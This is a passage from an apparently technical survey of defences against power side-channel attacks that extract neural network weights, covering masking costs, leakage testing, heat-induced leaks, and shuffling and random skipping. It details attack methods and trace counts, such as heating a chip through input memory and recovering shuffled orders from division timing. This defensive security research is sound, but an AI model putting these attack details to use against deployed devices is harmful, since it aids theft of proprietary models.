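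The researchers report that area-delay overhead fell from 5.4 to 4.7 times. Area-delay is area multiplied by running time, but both figures are ratios of lookup tables alone, and the second is closer to 4.8. With flip-flops and the slightly longer running time included, the overhead falls from about 6.1 to 5.7 times.

ModuloNET saved more by returning to arithmetic shares, which let it use ordinary adders. It uses 5,635 lookup tables and 5,009 flip-flops, compared with BoMaNet's 9,833 and 7,624, which are savings of about 43% and 34%. The two percentages are correct in the paper's abstract but swapped in its list of contributions.

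Dubey and colleagues expected the masking overhead to fall to a third. The number of lookup tables that masking adds fell only from 8,000 to 3,802, because ModuloNET also needs share converters, a masked activation function, a masked output stage and more random-number generators.

### The cost of masked software

Athanasiou and colleagues split the weights as well as the inputs, so every multiplication becomes four. These are the operations for one neuron with 784 inputs and a ReLU, leaving out the generation of random numbers:

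| | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 785 | 3,172 |
| Additions | 785 | 3,152 |
| Bitwise operations and comparisons | 2 | 132 |

A masked ReLU takes 174 operations instead of two, but with 784 inputs the weighted sum still accounts for most of the operations. In a convolutional layer that processes 25 pixels at a time, the masked sum takes only about 200 operations, so the ReLU takes nearly as many. Max pooling takes 298 operations for each comparison.

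Masking raises the total number of operations about fourfold, but in measurements fully connected networks took about 5.5 times as long to run. The operation count leaves out loading and storing numbers, and the masked program has twice as many numbers to move. On a 3.4 GHz desktop processor, the largest fully connected network went from about 2 milliseconds per image to 11.

Masking slowed the two convolutional networks less, by factors of 2.4 and 3.4. Athanasiou and colleagues attribute this to the order in which convolutions access memory, but a rough count from the layer sizes suggests that the masked convolutions were no faster per multiplication. The larger convolutional network performs about 2.8 million multiplications, and its masked version took about 49 cycles for each, the same as the fully connected network with 1,000 hidden neurons. Without masking, the convolutional network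 took about 21 cycles per multiplication and the fully connected network about 9. The convolutional network therefore slowed down less mainly because its unmasked program was already slower.

### Counting the random numbers

In the networks of Athanasiou and colleagues, each hidden neuron uses three random numbers for its weighted sum (one each for the dot product, the truncation and the addition of the bias) and five for ReLU. An output neuron has no ReLU and uses three. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons and k outputs therefore needs

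8m + 3k

random numbers for its gadgets. With 1,000 hidden neurons and ten outputs, this is 8,030.

That is a small part of the total, because the program also has to refresh the shares of every weight and bias before each inference. This network's 795,010 weights and biases each need their own random number, and its 784 inputs need another 784.

Generating the random numbers took far longer than using them. The fully masked network needed 223 million cycles per image, about 32 times as many as the unmasked one. When the researchers replaced the random numbers with constants, which removes the protection, the count fell to 38 million. The difference is about 230 cycles for each 32-bit random number, compared with 48 cycles for all the other work on each weight.

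Athanasiou and colleagues reduced the randomness by reusing it within a layer. All the weights and biases of a layer share one mask, and all its neurons use the same random numbers in their gadgets. For a layer with n inputs and m neurons, the numbers change as follows:

| Random numbers for | Original | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing weights and biases | mn + m | 1 |
| Weighted sums | 3m | 3 |
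| ReLU | 5m | 5 |
| Total | mn + 9m | 9 |

The number of random values needed now depends only on how many layers there are, not on their size. The example network goes from about 804,000 random numbers to 14: one for the inputs, nine for the hidden layer and four for the output layer. Its slowdown drops from 32 times to 5.5 times. The program still has to update every weight's share before each inference, but this takes one addition per weight.

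This is safe against an attacker who reads a single value, because each masked weight is still uniformly random on its own. The neurons of a layer also run in parallel, so none uses another's result. The next layer combines their outputs, which all carry the same mask, but its dot product starts from a fresh random number that hides every running total.

Max pooling needs more care in reusing random numbers. The comparisons within one group of activations build on each other, so reusing a number among them could cancel a mask. Separate groups are independent and can share random numbers, so a layer that pools four activations at a time needs 27 in total, however many groups it has.

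Reusing masks does reduce the safety margin, however. Suppose two weights, 3 and −2, have the same mask of 130. Modulo 256, their masked values are 129 and 124, which differ by 5, just as the weights do. An attacker who combines the two values therefore learns how far apart the weights are. Such second-order attacks are outside the scheme's security claims, but a processor could combine the values by accident if it loads one masked weight over another in the same register. If the two weights are equal, no bits change, whatever the mask is, whereas with separate masks half the bits would change on average. Even so, a leakage test on a very small network found no first-order leak.

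Masked hardware designs need random bits in every clock cycle. BoMaNet uses 73 per cycle and ModuloNET uses 96. ModuloNET needs fewer for its additions, so its higher total presumably comes from its converters and other gadgets. If ModuloNET's random number generators run throughout an inference, they produce about 280 million bits, or 35 megabytes, to protect a network whose weights fit into 0.4 megabytes. Brosch and colleagues list this demand among the main drawbacks of masking.

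BoMaNet generates its random numbers with Trivium, a cipher designed for small circuits that expands an 80-bit key into a long random-looking sequence. The generators account for 14% of the lookup tables and 20% of the flip-flops that masking adds.

### Programmable hardware

The FPGA designs from 2020 to 2022 are built around one network, so a manufacturer has to change the circuit to change the network's structure. Software can run any network but is slower. The coprocessor is a compromise between the two. It performs the masked arithmetic for programs running on a small processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set.

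The designers added five instructions. One sets the locations of the weights and inputs and the sizes of the layers for the coprocessor, one fetches an image, and the other three start the computation of an input, hidden or output layer. Programmers call these instructions through a library of C functions, so they can add or resize layers without knowing how the masking works. The complete system, including the processor, uses 4,797 lookup tables and 3,981 flip-flops.

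A program can also switch masking off for individual layers. The coprocessor has two adders, which process the two shares in a masked layer. In an unmasked layer, each adder takes half of the products, so the layer runs about twice as fast. The test network took 4,997 cycles with all layers unmasked and 10,150 with all layers masked. The masked layers also drew more power, so they must have used more than twice as much energy.

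Switching off masking makes sense for layers that aren't secret, such as those a company has taken unchanged from a public network. Dubey and colleagues also compare it to masking only the first and last rounds of a cipher, which are the easiest to attack. That comparison is a weaker argument when all of a network's weights are secret. Members of the same group had decided against partial masking in the ModuloNET study because attacks on the deeper parts of a computation keep improving.

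To compare speeds, the researchers scaled the results of several designs to a 784-512-10 network. The coprocessor would need about 467,000 cycles, only 14% more than ModuloNET, while Athanasiou and colleagues' software takes 19.7 million. The version of the coprocessor they built handles only fully connected binarised layers. They also describe circuits for 8-bit weights, convolutions, ReLU and max pooling, but give no figures for the area, time, energy or random numbers these would need.

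### The two chips

The MIT chip occupies 0.159 square millimetres and runs at 125 MHz. It is the only one of the nine designs with a published energy figure. It uses 5.5 times as much energy per inference as an unprotected version but takes up only 64% more area, so judging masking by chip area would badly underestimate its effect on a wearable's battery.

The chip also stores the model's parameters in encrypted form and protects the inputs against attacks that combine many points in a single trace. Dubey and colleagues report that it performs eight additions per cycle. At that rate, the 784-512-10 network would take about 0.4 milliseconds.

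The North Carolina State chip fits the RISC-V processor and its masked coprocessor on 10 square millimetres of silicon. Dubey and Aysu received the finished chips shortly before publishing, so they describe the layout but not the speed or energy use. The chip has eight memory blocks of 2 kilobytes each, which together hold about 131,000 bits. The 784-512-10 network has about 407,000 one-bit weights, too many to fit at once, so the chip would have to load weights from outside during the computation.

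The two chips' areas are a poor measure of how efficient their masking is. Moving from a 130 to a 28 nanometre process would by itself shrink a circuit by a factor of about 20, and the larger chip also contains a general-purpose processor.

### Why the overheads can't be ranked

BoMaNet's area multiplied by its running time is about 80 times that of MaskedNet. In their 2020 paper, Dubey and colleagues attributed the gap to MaskedNet's protection, which uses fewer resources and is less complete. A year later, they called the direct comparison unfair. MaskedNet adds hundreds of numbers in parallel, while BoMaNet adds one at a time, and the parallel design's area-time product is 68 times smaller even without masking. Masking multiplies this product by 5.2 for MaskedNet and 6.1 for BoMaNet.

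Even a comparison with the unmasked version can mislead if masking doesn't affect much of the circuitry. ModuloNET's convolutional version needs 1.9 times as many lookup tables as its unmasked counterpart, and the fully connected version needs 3.1 times as many. But masking adds a similar number to each, 3,066 to the convolutional version and 3,802 to the fully connected one. The convolutional ratio is lower because the unmasked convolutional circuit is almost twice as large as the unmasked fully connected one, mostly due to the logic that reads pixels in the right order.

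An inefficient unmasked version also makes the overhead of masking look smaller. Athanasiou and colleagues report a slowdown of about 5.4 times for a binarised network, but their program stores each weight of −1 or +1 as a 32-bit integer and uses ordinary multiplication. An unmasked program written for binarised networks could process 32 weights with a few bitwise instructions, and the slowdown from masking would look much larger compared with that.

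Shin and colleagues report a 42% improvement for ARMOR. If that carries over to the machine Athanasiou and colleagues used, ARMOR would still take more than three times as long as their unmasked program. The gap to a well-optimised binarised program would be wider.

Cycle counts are also hard to compare across platforms. The software of Athanasiou and colleagues takes 19.7 million cycles, 42 times as many as the coprocessor's 467,000. Dubey and colleagues label the software's figure as a microcontroller result, but it matches a measurement on the 3.4 GHz desktop processor, where that many cycles take about 6 milliseconds. The coprocessor takes longer, 47 milliseconds, at the 10 MHz used in its tests. It could probably run faster in a product, and it uses far less hardware than a desktop processor.

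### How large a masked network can be

The largest masked networks built so far are MaskedNet and ModuloNET, with about 2.9 million one-bit weights each. Dubey and colleagues used design software to work out the circuit for a version of ModuloNET with about 4,000 neurons in each hidden layer, or roughly 37 million weights. The logic grew in proportion to the width of the layers. Adding layers increases the running time but hardly any area is needed, since all the layers use the same masked circuits. The memory on the FPGA limits how large the network can be, because it has to hold all the weights.

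Among networks whose weights have more than one bit, the largest one masked in these studies is the 784-1000-10 network of Athanasiou and colleagues, which has 794,000 weights and ran on a desktop processor. On a microcontroller, the kind of device that attackers are most likely to target, the researchers ran a network with one hidden layer of 15 neurons. They had to reduce its inputs from 784 to 250 to fit it into memory, which left about 3,900 weights.

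Their software uses eight bytes per weight because it stores each weight as two 32-bit shares. Reusing one mask for a whole layer makes the second shares identical, so most of them should be unnecessary, but the researchers left a more compact format for later. In the current format, the 11 million weights of ResNet-18 would take up 88 megabytes, while the researchers' microcontroller has one megabyte of flash memory.

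## How masked networks are tested, and how they still leak

A security proof describes an idealised circuit or program, so designers also measure the physical device. They can try to attack it, but an attack may fail only because they targeted the wrong intermediate value or chose a poor leakage model. Many therefore use test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), a statistical test for any effect of the input on power consumption.

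### Fixed inputs against random inputs

Goodwill and colleagues proposed the test in 2011, in *A testing methodology for side channel resistance validation*. The tester records two groups of traces, one with the same input every time and the other with a new random input every time. A masked device draws fresh shares for every inference in both groups, so the two groups should have the same average power at any moment. In an unmasked device, the averages usually differ. Suppose the weight is 3 and the random inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 6, as in the earlier example of correlation power analysis. In binary, the products contain 2.5 ones on average, but with a fixed input of 5 the product always contains four.

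Welch's t-statistic compares the difference between the averages with the difference that noise alone would cause:

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two groups' average power at one sample position, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. The ModuloNET study and a later one on the same design mistakenly print n² instead of n. The tester calculates t for every position in the trace, and the device fails if any value is above 4.5 or below −4.5. At a single position, chance alone produces such a value about seven times in a million.

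If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 bits, the example's 1.5-bit difference reaches the threshold with about 1,800 traces in each group. Because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, a million traces in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 bits.

The tester doesn't have to guess a weight or choose a leakage model. Schneider and Moradi (2015) explain in *Leakage Assessment Methodology* that the test also depends less on the device's architecture. To look for second-order leakage at one moment, the tester centres and squares the samples, then applies the same formula.

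A failed test doesn't prove that an attacker can recover the weights. Goodwill and colleagues designed their test so that a device can fail even if no one has extracted a secret, and Schneider notes that a leak detected by a single test isn't always exploitable. For example, a chip that loads an unmasked image will fail, but the attacker already knows the image. A leak-free device can also fail by chance if the traces are long. With 30,000 independent samples per trace, nearly one such device in five will cross the threshold somewhere. Repeating the test with new traces helps identify these false alarms, since a real leak should reappear at the same position.

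Passing Welch's t-test is harder to interpret than failing it. A pass covers only one device, one measurement set-up, one number of traces and one order, so Athanasiou and colleagues go too far when they write that an attack on a device that passes should do no better than random guessing. In *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, Standaert (2017) criticises evaluators for treating the test as a pass-fail check without defining what "safe" means. Bronchain, Schneider and Standaert add in *Multi-Tuple Leakage Detection and the Dependent Signal Issue* that the test relies on assumptions about the samples and that its ability to detect leaks depends strongly on its parameters.

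The number of traces the test needs also depends on the fixed input. In the example, an input of 1 gives a product with two ones in binary, only half a bit from the average, so the test would need nine times as many traces as with an input of 5.

The test also can't detect leaks that depend only on the weights. Both groups use the same weights, so such a leak changes both averages equally and cancels out. MaskedNet and ModuloNET read unmasked weights from memory in every inference, and passing the test is no evidence that this step is safe.

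### Turning the random numbers off

A test may find no leak only because the equipment is too poor to detect one. Dubey and colleagues ruled this out for MaskedNet by switching off its random number generator. The circuit still performed every masked operation, but the masks no longer changed, so it was as vulnerable as an unmasked one. They used correlation power analysis instead of TVLA and targeted the adder tree, the activation function and the output layer. The attacks succeeded on all three with the generator off and failed with it on.

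They report three trace counts:

| Attack | Random numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Off | Succeeds at about 200 traces |
| First-order | On | Fails at 100,000 traces |
| Second-order, on the activation function | On | Succeeds at about 3,700 traces |

The second-order attack succeeded, which shows that the measurements were good enough to expose the two shares together. It took about 18 times as many traces as the attack with the random numbers turned off.

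Dubey and colleagues don't state which operation the figure of 200 traces refers to. It is most likely the activation function, since they present the figure alongside the second-order attack and describe the targets as the same. This would also explain why the figure is so far below the 40,000 to 45,000 traces needed to attack the adder tree in the unprotected design.

The number of traces needed is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation. By the same calculation as before, success at 200 traces implies a correlation of about 0.28, compared with about 0.02 for the adder tree. The predicted activity therefore explained roughly 8% of the variation in power instead of 0.04%. An attack on the tree's second stage predicts a sum of only four pixels, while nearly 200 registers in that stage alone change at the same time. By the time the data reaches the activation function, the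 tree has combined all the pixels into one sum, so predicting that sum probably covers much more of the chip's activity.

But predicting the sum requires all 784 of the neuron's weights. An attacker who already knows them could find the bias with 200 traces, but one who doesn't couldn't recover them this way. The MaskedNet paper's abstract gives 200 as the number of traces for attacking the unprotected design. The adder tree's figure is more realistic for an attacker who starts without any weights, and the group's later ModuloNET study uses 40,000.

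The attack's failure at 100,000 traces is strong evidence that the activation function's masking works, because even a twentieth of the original correlation would have been detectable after about 80,000 traces. It is weaker evidence for the adder tree, because 100,000 is little more than twice the number of traces needed without masking. If a flaw had left half of the correlation intact, the attack would have needed around 170,000 traces, so this test would have missed the flaw.

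### Tests on reduced networks

Later designs went through TVLA with more traces. The group's Boolean-masked designs, BoMaNet and its successor, showed no first-order leak in millions of traces. ModuloNET and the software of Athanasiou and colleagues passed as well, but on smaller networks than the ones the studies describe:

| | ModuloNET | Software of Athanasiou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Device | FPGA at 1.5 MHz | ARM Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz |
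| Network measured | 784-64-64-64-10 | 2-2-2 |
| Random numbers off | Leaks | Leaks with 100,000 traces |
| Random numbers on | Passes with 1 million fixed and 1 million random traces | Passes with 1 million traces |
| Second-order test | Not reported | Leaks with 1 million traces |

Dubey and colleagues shortened their test by reducing ModuloNET's hidden layers from 1,024 neurons to 64. The full network takes 1.9 seconds per image at the slow clock speed they used to get clean measurements, so two million inferences would have taken about 45 days. The smaller network needs about 59,000 cycles, or 40 milliseconds, per image, so two million take less than a day.

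They argue that the smaller network is representative because the circuit processes neurons one at a time on the same hardware. This is reasonable, since extra neurons mostly repeat operations already tested. They also tested the masked activation function, both share converters, the comparator and the multiplexer separately. For a short, randomly chosen part of the inference, they increased the number of traces to 10 million and still found no leak.

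In the first layer, ModuloNET normally masks each pixel just before using it, so the unmasked pixels would have made the test fail. The researchers therefore built a second version that creates and stores all the shares beforehand, and measured only what happens afterwards. This avoids the false alarm, but it also excludes the creation of the shares from the test.

Athanasiou and colleagues measured a much smaller network, with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and 12 weights and biases. It still used the masked dot product, truncation, bias addition and ReLU, and a trace needed only about 30,000 samples. The researchers ran fixed and random inputs in random order, so that slow changes in the device or its surroundings would affect both groups equally.

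The network contained no convolution or max pooling, so the gadgets for those operations have security proofs but no leakage measurements. Its dot products add up only two products, whereas a neuron in a digit classifier adds up 784. A longer loop may lead the compiler to move shares between registers and memory differently, which can create leaks that the proof doesn't cover.

The version that reuses random numbers also passed, but the size of the test matters even more here, because only four weights shared a mask, whereas hundreds of thousands can in a real layer. The test also didn't cover generating the random numbers or initially splitting the data into shares, because a PC did both and sent the results to the microcontroller. A product would have to do both on the chip, where they could leak.

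### A leak in a rebuilt ModuloNET

Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) tested ModuloNET independently in *Bake It Till You Make It*. The original circuit wasn't public, so they rebuilt it from the published description, with 100 inputs, 64 neurons per hidden layer and ten outputs. Their first version failed TVLA with only 100,000 traces.

Mehta and colleagues traced the fault with VERICA, a program that checks masked circuits against formal models of an attacker. The converter from Boolean to arithmetic shares was secure against ordinary probes but not against glitch-extended ones. The published circuit stores each activation as two one-bit shares, reads them back from memory, and then adds random bits to make them wide enough for the conversion. They fixed the leak by adding the random bits before storing the shares. The corrected circuit passed with two million traces.

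Dubey and colleagues had proved their converters secure only against ordinary probes, so the flaw doesn't contradict their proof. It may not affect their circuit either. Their measurements revealed no leak, so Mehta and colleagues suspect that Dubey's team had dealt with the problem in a way the paper's diagram doesn't show.

### Heating the chip with its own inputs

The corrected circuit still leaked when it got hot. Masking requires each share's power consumption to be independent of the other share, but both shares draw current from the same supply. When one share's circuit draws more current, the supply voltage drops slightly, which changes how much power the other share's circuit draws.

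Even a small interaction of this kind can create a first-order leak. Suppose that the power equals the number of ones in two one-bit shares, plus a small amount ε if both are 1:

| Secret | Possible shares | Average number of ones | Average extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 | 1 | ε/2 |
| 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction makes the average power, which would otherwise be the same for both secrets, differ by ε/2. An attacker then no longer has to square or multiply samples to find the secret.

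Earlier researchers used a climate chamber to show that heat can make masked FPGA circuits leak. Mehta and colleagues heated the chip through the memory that stores the network's inputs. Changing a bit uses energy, so an attacker can send images with alternating patterns of zeros and ones to make as many bits as possible change in every clock cycle.

The researchers couldn't heat the chip with alternating images during TVLA, because the test requires its own fixed and random inputs. They instead added 120 memory blocks to the FPGA design and wrote alternating patterns to them while the network ran. This brought the total to 131 of the chip's 135 large memory blocks. The board had no temperature sensor, so they measured the heating on another board with the same type of FPGA. That chip reached 42.1 °C with ordinary images and 72.9 °C with alternating ones, which is within its permitted range.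 It took about 20 minutes to approach its peak temperature.

TVLA with two million traces found no leak in the cool chip but did find one in the hot chip. The researchers then attacked the hidden and output layers with correlation power analysis:

| Attack | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, random numbers off, cool | 230,000 traces | 70,000 traces |
| First-order, random numbers on, cool | Fails at 1 million | Fails at 500,000 |
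| Second-order, random numbers on, cool | 200,000 traces | 200,000 traces |
| First-order, random numbers on, heated by memory | 880,000 traces | About 200,000 traces |
| First-order, random numbers on, climate chamber | 70,000 traces | 110,000 traces |

On the heated chip, the correct weights stood out from 14 wrong guesses. The researchers present this as an example of how an attacker could extract the weights. They did not recover a whole network.

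Oddly, attacking the hidden layer of the masked circuit in the climate chamber took fewer traces than attacking the same layer of the cool circuit with masking effectively disabled. Heat may have changed the signal or the noise in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate heat's effect on the shares. In the chamber, the attacks on the two layers were about equally effective, whereas heating by memory exposed the output layer more. The researchers suggest this may be because the chamber heats the chip more evenly.

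A second-order attack on this design was easier than an attack that relied on heating. It took 200,000 traces on the cool chip, less than a quarter of the number needed for the hidden layer when memory heated the chip. This result also weakens a comparison that Dubey and colleagues make in the ModuloNET study. They note that the best mathematical attack needed about 3 million queries to extract a three-layer network, and argue that passing TVLA with about a million traces makes a side-channel attack similarly difficult. But they used TVLA to test only for first-order leaks, so passing it didn't rule out a second-order attack with fewer traces.

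The added memory also makes the experiment less realistic. Mehta and colleagues argue that a larger network would offer even more input memory to heat, and cite accelerators with over 1,000 memory blocks. But a 784-pixel image takes only about 6,300 bits, which fits in one of the FPGA's 36-kilobit blocks. A device that stores one small image at a time would therefore give the attacker little memory to heat. Accelerators that store many images, or much larger images, are more plausible targets.

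The exact physical cause is also uncertain. The researchers point to changes in signal delays, which can cause glitches. One register's delay fell from 793 picoseconds at 25 °C to 783 at 61.5 °C, then rose to 807 at 73.6 °C. The researchers leave a fuller explanation to later work.

A designer can respond by keeping the inputs in memory outside the chip, where rewriting them heats the circuit less. But this limits how fast the network can receive data, and some devices have no external memory. Arranging the internal memory to use less power could also help, but nobody has shown that it removes the leak. At a minimum, designers should test a masked chip at the highest temperature it can reach in use as well as at room temperature.

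### Registers that let glitches through

ModuloNET's masked AND gates rely on registers to stop glitches, but the simulations by Reefat and colleagues described earlier suggest that registers only weaken the glitches. Unwanted (parasitic) capacitance inside a register carries a small part of each glitch from the input to the output.

In the researchers' simulations, the domain-oriented gate leaked more with four registers than with two. Each register draws current when the clock changes, and this current depends slightly on the data. The leak persisted when the researchers connected several gates in two stages. The activation function and comparator of ModuloNET contain similar chains of gates.

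The simulation shows that a leak exists, but not how many traces an attacker would need. Because it had no noise, the researchers couldn't sensibly use a t-test, so they calculated what share of the total variation in power came from differences between the secret values. Without noise, any share above zero counts as a leak. ModuloNET's FPGA, by contrast, passed leakage testing with up to 10 million real traces. The simulated leak is more relevant to custom chips, such as the one from North Carolina State University, if that chip uses the same kind of gate.

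The researchers recommend separating the shares in time, so that signals that together could reveal a secret never arrive at the same moment. One such design, E-ISW, adds delays to the masked AND gate of Ishai and colleagues. It showed no leak at the normal supply of 1.1 volts, but it isn't immune to tampering, since a narrow leak appeared when the researchers lowered the supply to 0.8 volts. E-ISW takes fewer clock cycles than domain-oriented masking, but each cycle has to be longer and the circuit produces results less often. The researchers also mention time-sharing masking and a second layer of pipeline registers as possible solutions, but didn't simulate either.

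Higher-order masking alone might not solve the problem. The researchers warn that if a glitch carries information about all the shares past a register, it could create a first-order leak no matter how many shares there are. They expect such leaks to be small because the necessary glitches occur only for some combinations of data.

### Processors that recombine shares

A processor can combine two shares even when the program keeps them in separate registers and never overwrites one with the other. Processors contain internal storage that programs can't address, such as buffers for values on their way to memory or to the arithmetic unit. One share can replace the other in such a buffer and leak the secret.

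Manufacturers usually keep these internal details secret. Zeitschner and Moradi (2026) point out in *CoMEMS* that this leaves software developers unaware of features that could undermine their masking. Mahdion and Oswald write in *Efficiently Detecting Masking Flaws in Software Implementations* that, before their work, the best way to find such flaws was a higher-order version of the fixed-against-random test. A developer who finds a flaw this way still has to work out which instructions cause the leak.

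Zeitschner and Moradi try to prevent the leak during compilation. An earlier tool, PoMMES, converts masked C code into ARM instructions and assigns registers according to a cautious leakage model that doesn't depend on a particular processor. Its programs took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long to run as those from the standard GCC compiler. The later CoMEMS uses the same leakage model but removes almost all of this slowdown. However, the comparison is with unoptimised GCC output, so developers who normally use optimised code may still notice a slowdown.

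Researchers tested six masked programs in simulation and with power measurements on ARM Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M3 processors. Athanasiou and colleagues tested their masked network on a Cortex-M4. It passed, which suggests that the compiled program didn't recombine shares in a detectable way on that chip. A different processor, compiler version or network size could produce a different sequence of instructions, so a manufacturer would have to test the final program again.

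### Attackers outside the proofs

The proofs for ModuloNET and for the software of Athanasiou and colleagues don't cover second-order attacks. Such attacks have succeeded against MaskedNet and the rebuilt ModuloNET. MaskedNet has no formal proof, only measurements.

Dubey and colleagues also exclude profiled attacks, which could exploit ModuloNET's unmasked weights. This leaves out a realistic attacker who buys an identical FPGA, programs it with known weights and learns how its power consumption depends on the weights it reads from memory. Splitting the weights into shares makes this much harder, although a profiled attack can still combine leaks from both shares.

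MaskedNet does not test several stronger attacks, including deep-learning attacks, in which a neural network learns to recognise the leak, and horizontal attacks, which combine measurements from many moments within a single trace. Horizontal attacks could work well against neural networks because a chip may use the same weight or mask many times in one inference.

Both groups also assume the attacker doesn't inject faults. Athanasiou and colleagues further exclude malformed inputs, which arguably include images designed to heat the chip. Dubey and colleagues let the attacker choose the inputs, so heating through the input memory falls within their attacker model. Lowering the supply voltage to increase a leak would be tampering.

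A fault attacker could target the random number generator instead of the weights. If a voltage pulse made the generator repeat the same output, the network would still run normally, but its masking would be disabled. MaskedNet would then be in the same state as in the control experiment, where a first-order attack succeeded after about 200 traces.

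## Shuffling, random skipping and other cheaper defences

Masking at least doubles a network's arithmetic. Several defences with less overhead don't split the values into shares, but make them harder to find in a power trace. The chip can compute its products in a random order, skip some of them, or pause for random lengths of time. These are all forms of hiding, and an attacker can usually overcome them with more traces. Designers can use them instead of masking or combine the two.

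### Computing the products in random order

A chip can add up a neuron's products in any order and get the same sum, apart from rounding in floating-point networks. With shuffling, it draws a new random order for each inference. Correlation power analysis (CPA) compares traces at the same moment, but with shuffling the chip usually handles a different weight at that moment from one trace to the next.

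Suppose the targeted product is equally likely to occur at any of n moments. At each moment, only one trace in n contains it, so the covariance between the predictions and the power shrinks by a factor of n. The noise stays about the same, so the correlation falls by about the same factor. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker needs about n² times as many.

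The attacker can recover part of this loss by adding up the power at all n moments. The total always contains the targeted product, so the covariance returns to its original size. But the total also contains the noise from n moments. If the noise is independent from one moment to the next, its standard deviation is √n times as large. The correlation then falls by only √n, and the attacker needs n times as many traces:

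| Possible positions | Extra traces, attacking one moment | Extra traces, adding up all moments |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 49× | 7× |
| 64 | 4,096× | 64× |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576× | 1,024× |

The other products in the total act as noise, but an attacker who controls the inputs can remove most of it by setting the other inputs to zero. Brosch, Probst and Sigl, in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling*, guarded against this by shuffling both the neurons in a layer and the multiplications within each neuron. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier paper's estimate that an attack on a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million traces, and calls this impractical. At 1,000 traces per second, recording them would take about 13 hours.

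### How the random order leaks

Programs usually shuffle with the Fisher-Yates algorithm. It works through a list from the end and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one at or before its position. To choose among the first m entries, the program divides a random number by m and uses the remainder.

Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023), in *BLACKJACK*, showed that this division reveals the order. The processor they tested, an ARM Cortex-M0+, has no division circuit and divides by repeated shifting and subtraction, so the time and power a division takes depend on the numbers. The attacker already knows m, because it falls by one at each step. They trained classifiers that identified the random number from a single trace without errors. The attacker can then work out each swap, put the pieces of the trace back in order and proceed as if nothing had been shuffled.

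Puškáč and colleagues hide the remainder with a multiplicative mask. For each m, the program stores two secret numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by m. If m is 7 and the random number is 12, the remainder should be 5. The secret numbers could be 3 and 5, since 15 leaves a remainder of 1. The program multiplies 12 by 3 and adds a random multiple of 7, such as 28, to get 64. Dividing 64 by 7 leaves 1, and multiplying this by the second secret number gives 5. The last step uses doubling, addition and subtraction instead of division. An attacker who can read the division sees 64 and 1, but not 5.

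The researchers calculate that guessing all the secret numbers for a layer with 20 inputs would take about 2⁴⁵ attempts. However, they assume that these numbers stay the same between inferences. An attacker who reads the remainder from each trace might therefore treat it as a known input and the second secret number as a weight, and recover the secret numbers one at a time with CPA. The researchers didn't test this.

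The protected algorithm takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary Fisher-Yates to shuffle 100 inputs and 3.4 times as long for 1,000. This adds little to the network's total running time, because shuffling time grows with the number of inputs, while the number of multiplications grows with the square of that number. Compared with ordinary shuffling, a network with 100 neurons per layer takes 4% longer, and one with 1,000 takes 0.49% longer. Compared with no shuffling, the increase is 4% to 10%. The algorithm stores the secret numbers in two arrays, each almost as long as the largest layer.

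Puškáč and colleagues tested the design on an ARM Cortex-M4 with a network whose first neuron has seven inputs. CPA recovered an unprotected weight after a few hundred traces but failed on the shuffled network with 50,000. By the square rule, 49 times as many traces, or roughly 10,000 to 25,000, should have been enough, so added noise can't fully explain the failure. They varied only one input, so every running sum after the targeted product also depended on that input, which may have favoured wrong candidates. They didn't try adding up the power readings from the seven moments, and they leave other ways of analysing shuffled traces to future work.

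### Shuffling in hardware

Ganesan and colleagues avoid the division. Their BlackJack circuit, inside the processor, supplies the index of the next weight or neuron whenever the program requests it. It adds 0.56% to the running time on average, 2.46% to the chip's area and 3.28% to its power. A formal verification tool found no leak in the circuit itself.

In the same study, software shuffling doubled the running time on average, whereas Puškáč and colleagues report an increase of at most 10%. The difference is probably mainly because the slower program draws a new order for every neuron, while Puškáč and colleagues draw one order per layer and reuse it for every neuron. Reusing the order saves time but gives an attacker many chances to observe it in the same trace.

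Shuffling protects far less than Ganesan and colleagues claim. By the square rule, shuffling 64 weights raises the number of traces needed from the 100 in their unshuffled attack to about 410,000, which takes less than seven minutes at 1,000 traces per second. They estimate 4 × 10⁷⁸ years for one neuron at the same rate, because they assume that the number of traces needed is proportional to the number of possible orders, which is 64 factorial, or about 10⁸⁹. But CPA doesn't have to try every order. It only needs the targeted product to occur at the observed moment often enough.

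Their experiment was too small to reveal the difference. They shuffled 16 weights, and the attack still failed with 1,000 traces. It had needed 30 traces without shuffling, so by the square rule it should need about 7,700 (30 × 16²) with shuffling.

BlackJack also produces only some of the possible orders. It divides the weights into 16 groups, picks a group at random and takes the next weight in that group. The first multiplication in a neuron therefore always uses the first weight of one of the groups, so there are only 16 candidates even if the neuron has thousands of weights. For these 16 weights, the correlation falls by a factor of only 16. The circuit shuffles the neurons in the same way, which adds another factor of 16. An attack on the first multiplication of a layer would then need 256² times as many traces, or about 6.6 million instead of 100. Collecting them at 1,000 per second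 would take less than two hours. Later weights in each group can appear in more positions and are harder to recover.

### Skipping multiplications at random

MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, skips some of the multiplications in the first layer. The designer marks the pixels that matter most for accuracy, and the chip always processes these. It skips each of the others with a fixed probability, such as 50%. Unlike most defences, this reduces the amount of arithmetic.

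Skipping disrupts CPA because the device processes the same weight at different times in different traces, and the attacker no longer knows which products the running sum contains. If nine skippable pixels come before the targeted weight, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of products. The number of traces needed should therefore grow exponentially with the number of skippable pixels.

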